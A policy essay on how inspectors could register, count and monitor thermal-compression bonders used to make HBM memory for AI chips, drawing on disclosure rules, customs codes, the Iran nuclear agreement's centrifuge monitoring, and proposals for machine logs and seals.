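Inspectors often check a random sample to save time, but a sample of bonders would usually catch large violations and often miss small ones. If 18 of a company's 200 machines are missing, a random check of 25 serial numbers has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is missing, the chance falls to 12.5%. Inspectors would therefore have to see every machine to be sure that none is missing.

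Counting the bonders is manageable. If a pair of inspectors could check 20 machines a day, they could count 1,200 in 60 working days, plus travel. Confirming what each machine makes would take longer, especially in factories that package processors.

If an owner can't find a machine, they would have to report it within a day or so and open the relevant records and buildings to inspectors. Until someone finds the machine or proves it was destroyed, inspectors would add its full possible output to the ceiling, starting from the last day they saw it. A bonder last seen six months ago would add about 290,000 stacks. The manufacturer could also refuse parts and service for that serial number.

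### What public records already show

Some of this information is already public. Hanmi disclosed the buyer, value and contract dates of SK hynix's June 2026 order. ASMPT usually announces the number of machines in an order but not the buyer's name. ASMPT and K&S have published running totals of the TC bonders they have supplied, so they evidently keep some record of past sales.

Hanmi's sale to a Taiwanese foundry shows how much can be missing from the public record. 이 reported in September 2026 that Hanmi had begun supplying machines for packaging AI processors, the first Korean 2.5D bonders to pass a Taiwanese foundry's tests for volume production. The order reportedly covered ten or more machines, but the buyer's name and the order's value are not public. Companies on South Korea's main stock market have to disclose a supply contract only if it is worth at least 5% of the previous year's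 sales. For Hanmi that is about 28.8 billion won, and people in the industry think this order was slightly smaller.

SK hynix's June order was worth 44.2 billion won, or about 7.7% of Hanmi's 2025 sales according to TrendForce, well over the disclosure threshold. But an order for nine HBM bonders at 3 billion won each would total 27 billion won and could go undisclosed. If each machine bonded 1,000 dies an hour, the nine could make more than five million 12-high stacks a year. The threshold also rises with Hanmi's sales, so if the company sells 785 billion won of equipment in 2026, as Sangsangin Securities forecast, an order for 13 machines could go undisclosed in 2027.

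Even when an order's value is public, the number of machines may not be. The usual estimate of 14 or 15 machines for the June order assumes a price per machine. If the Taiwanese order was for at least ten machines and worth less than 28.8 billion won, each cost less than 2.9 billion. The foundry could have bought ten at almost that price or 14 at 2 billion each.

Customs data have other gaps. SK hynix and Samsung buy many of their bonders from Korean makers, and a machine that stays in Korea leaves no export record. TC bonders that do cross a border fall under the international customs code for chip-assembly equipment, 8486.40, which also covers wire bonders, tools for making photomasks and wafer-handling machines. Customs officers could pick out TC bonders if exporters had to give the model and serial number on each form.

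Inspectors could check the number of machines that makers report against their public accounts. If Hanmi reported far fewer machines than its revenue implied, it would have to explain the difference. But a 5% error in the average price would shift an estimate of 140 machines by seven, so the accounts cannot replace a count of the machines.

### What existing verification plans offer

Scher and Thiergart propose several measures for the AI chip supply chain that would also suit bonders. Companies at key points in the chain would register their production facilities and document each transfer and storage of components, a practice known as chain of custody. At chip factories, inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that production capacity matched what the owner had declared. For a bonder, the chain of custody would run from the maker's factory to the buyer's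 cleanroom, and would then have to continue for ten years or more, through resales, upgrades and changes of product. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

Baker proposes that states report their chip-making machines. Inspectors would search chip factories for undeclared machines and monitor what the factories buy. Where a few suppliers dominate, inspectors might also place cameras and perimeter monitors at the suppliers' plants. Monitoring suppliers would suit TC bonders, because Hanmi alone makes most of those sold for HBM.

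American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile factories in a similar way. Thirty of them lived near each plant and examined anything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Guards at a factory gate could easily spot a complete bonder, but they would have to search many more packages to find a bond head, which is much smaller. Baker leaves open exactly which equipment inspectors should monitor, including whether they should monitor packaging machines.

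Wasil and colleagues also suggest tracking equipment across borders by looking for unexplained surges in customs data, and they point to Blue Lantern, an American programme for arms exports. Under Blue Lantern, officials can check a buyer before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The programme may be a closer model for bonders than most arms control because it applies to goods that companies sell for profit. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could evade customs monitoring by manufacturing equipment locally or using older chips. It could also build its own bonders or keep old ones. Their method of estimating a factory's output from its lithography machines also needs changes for packaging, where the same machine might stack memory one month and attach processors the next.

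Koopmanschap and Barten propose normally refusing transfers of chip-making equipment to anyone outside the agreement. A bonder register could adopt the same rule, but bonder makers would lose sales in any country that didn't join.

### How inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges

The closest precedent for counting production machines is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. Each centrifuge adds a small amount of capacity, so the negotiators could limit enrichment by limiting the number and type of centrifuges.

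*Annex I*, published by the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, sets out the technical terms. For ten years, Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, all at its Natanz plant. It would store the surplus machines in a separate hall there, under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a broken one, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s only if the stock of spares fell to 500 or below, and no faster than machines were failing.

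The agreement also covered the parts that are hardest to make, the rotor tubes and bellows. Rotor tubes are the cylinders that spin inside each centrifuge, and bellows are the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. Iran would give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, including those inside working centrifuges, and report any changes for 20 years. Inspectors could count and number them. Iran would also declare the equipment that made these parts, such as the machines that wind fibre into tubes, and the IAEA could monitor that equipment continuously.

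A bonder register could copy much of the Iran agreement's system for monitoring centrifuges. Bond heads would take the place of centrifuge rotors, and inspectors would monitor the factories that make heads as well as those that assemble bonders. Idle bonders could go into sealed storage, and owners could replace failed bonders only one for one. The agreement also called for a standard way to measure the performance of several types of centrifuge. Bonders need the same kind of test because their published speeds vary widely.

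The agreement also required Iran, for ten years, to enrich uranium only with gas centrifuges, which ruled out lasers and several other methods. States could similarly promise to stack memory only on registered machines, including hybrid bonders.

Overlooking one bonder would matter much more than overlooking one centrifuge. If inspectors had missed one of the 5,060 centrifuges Iran was permitted at Natanz, they would have missed about 0.02% of its permitted capacity there, whereas one missed bonder could supply a hidden data centre with memory. Inspectors can also find traces of uranium by wiping surfaces, but bonding memory leaves nothing comparable.

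Access would have to be quicker as well. If the IAEA suspected secret activity at an undeclared site, the agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle the dispute and carry out the solution. Running continuously for that long, a bonder placing 1,000 dies an hour could build 48,000 12-high stacks, almost enough for a hidden data centre of 10,000 H100s, and the owner could then move the machine before inspectors arrived. At declared nuclear sites, states that accept the IAEA's stricter rules can get as little as two hours' notice of an inspection, according to Baker. A bonder register would need something similar for suspected sites.

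The largest difference is that bonders are ordinary commercial goods, which competing companies buy, upgrade and resell in several countries, and a new one is no sign of wrongdoing. Iran's centrifuges belonged to one state programme, and the agreement confined enrichment to a single site. However, Iran made its own centrifuges, while a state that imports bonders leaves records with foreign makers that it cannot erase.

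That evidence would matter if inspections stopped. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and in June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under it. As a result, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making and holding, and IAEA (2025) states that the agency will not be able to restore that knowledge. If a state expelled bonder inspectors, makers elsewhere could still report how many bonders they had shipped there, but nobody could reliably reconstruct how many the state had built itself.

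A declaration that inspectors cannot check with a visit is little better. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had also had no access since June 2025 to the sites bombed by Israel and the United States (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

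### Recording what each machine does

A register of bonders gives only an upper limit on production. If inspectors also knew how many dies each machine had bonded, they could estimate actual production much more accurately. For example, 100 bonders running for 7,000 hours a year at 1,000 dies an hour could build about 58 million 12-high stacks. If their logs recorded only 280 million placements, an average of 400 an hour, the factory could have built no more than about 23 million.

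The logs would be most useful for showing that registered machines had not secretly made extra memory. Inspectors could compare the logged placements with the number of dies that entered the factory and the number of finished and scrapped stacks. The owner would have to falsify all of these records consistently to hide production. The logs would not cover unregistered machines, and the factory could still speed up the following year.

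Small amounts would still be hard to detect in a large factory. Fifty thousand 12-high stacks take 600,000 placements, or about 0.2% of the 280 million in the example. Ordinary errors in scrap records could be larger.

The owner also controls the computer that writes the log, and could delete entries, run the machine with recording off, or label memory dies as processor dies. A count from a separate instrument would be harder to falsify. Baker suggests fitting instruments to chip-making machines or to their power supply to measure production. Power readings from a bonder could mislead inspectors, because a head that only tacks dies can stay at one temperature and may not draw a separate pulse of power for each die. A sensor that counted each time the head pressed down would work for both full bonds and tacking.

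A camera could provide another check by recording each wafer that leaves the bonder. A wafer of about 500 base dies becomes about 500 stacks, so 50,000 stacks would fill about 100 wafers. Counting the wafers could confirm the rough total without a close view of the dies. The camera would also show if someone moved the machine or opened the counter.

Inspectors could seal an idle machine's power connection or lock its bond heads in a sealed cabinet. An ordinary seal reveals tampering only at the next visit. If that were three months away, a bonder could make about 145,000 stacks before then. Electronic seals that report their condition to inspectors, like those Iran agreed to, would give much earlier warning. An owner that needed the capacity could unseal a machine after telling the inspectors.

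None of this appears to have been tried on a TC bonder. Engineers would need to test whether a counter survives years of vibration and heat, and how easily an expert could feed it false signals. Until then, inspectors shouldn't subtract a machine from the ceiling just because its log shows no work.

Logs also contain valuable secrets. A complete log would include the temperatures and forces of the bonding recipe, which strongly affect a machine's output. Even a count of dies placed can be sensitive, since anyone who also knows how many good stacks were shipped can work out the factory's yield.

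At the end of each day, inspectors could collect a total and a hash from each machine and leave the detailed log in the factory. The hash is a short code calculated from the log, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the file afterwards. Inspectors would ask to see the log only if the totals didn't add up. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar use of hashes to record the activity of AI chips. A hash can't show that the log was true when the machine wrote it, so inspectors would still need the separate counter.

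### Who would have to take part

A register would need the cooperation of at least six countries.

| Country | Main companies | What the register would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha Semitech, SK hynix, Samsung | Sales records for at least 84% of the HBM bonder market by revenue, and probably most HBM bonders in use |
| Singapore | ASMPT, K&S | Records of more than 600 TC bonders, most of them for logic chips |
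| Japan | Yamaha Robotics, Toray Engineering | Records of older machines, including many sold to Samsung |
| Netherlands | Besi | Records of TC and hybrid bonder sales |
| United States | Micron, Intel | Access to two large fleets, though some of the machines are abroad |
| China | CXMT, PrecisioNext | The location of imported bonders, and any count of those built in China |

The register would also need to cover Taiwan, where foundries and packaging contractors use TC bonders to assemble AI processors. Taiwan is not a UN member, which complicates any treaty, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under special arrangements.

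South Korea is the most important country to persuade. Its companies make most of the world's HBM and most of the bonders, so it would bear much of the cost of inspections. It would also have the best information for starting a register.

China's reason for caution is that a list of its bonders would show American officials which foreign machines its memory industry depends on, and they could use the list to tighten export controls. China might want a guarantee that registered machines would continue to receive parts and service. Other states might hesitate to give one, because it would help CXMT increase its output.

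Bonder makers would worry about keeping their customer lists confidential. Hanmi has not named its Taiwanese buyer, and ASMPT often doesn't say who placed an order. If the register leaked, competitors would learn which customers to approach, and technical details could be used in court in patent disputes like those between Hanmi and Hanwha. Makers inside the agreement might also lose sales to makers outside it that promised buyers secrecy.

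Customers could use the number of working bonders at a memory firm to help predict its future supply and negotiate prices. Inspections could also interrupt production. SK hynix's projected HBM revenue for 2025 is roughly $250,000 to $315,000 per bonder per day, so stopping a machine for a day could be expensive if it is busy, though it would cost almost nothing if the machine is idle.

Nuclear inspectors have handled similar worries. The Iran agreement asked the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets". Under American and Russian arms treaties, Baker writes, the host country typically escorts the inspectors, checks their equipment and supplies some of it, while the inspectors make sure nobody has sabotaged the equipment. A bonder register could also keep company names from other governments and publish only national totals. Koopmanschap and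 Barten did not assess such legal and commercial obstacles, so it is hard to say how much access companies would accept.

The countries do not all have to join at once. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and an incomplete system for AI could make it easier to add stricter checks later. South Korea, Singapore, Japan and the Netherlands could begin by recording the serial number and destination of every new bonder their companies sell. Most of the HBM bonders in use in 2030 will probably be machines sold after 2025, so sales records that began in 2027 could cover a large part of that fleet before inspectors visited any factories. The records would leave out older machines and any that China builds for itself.
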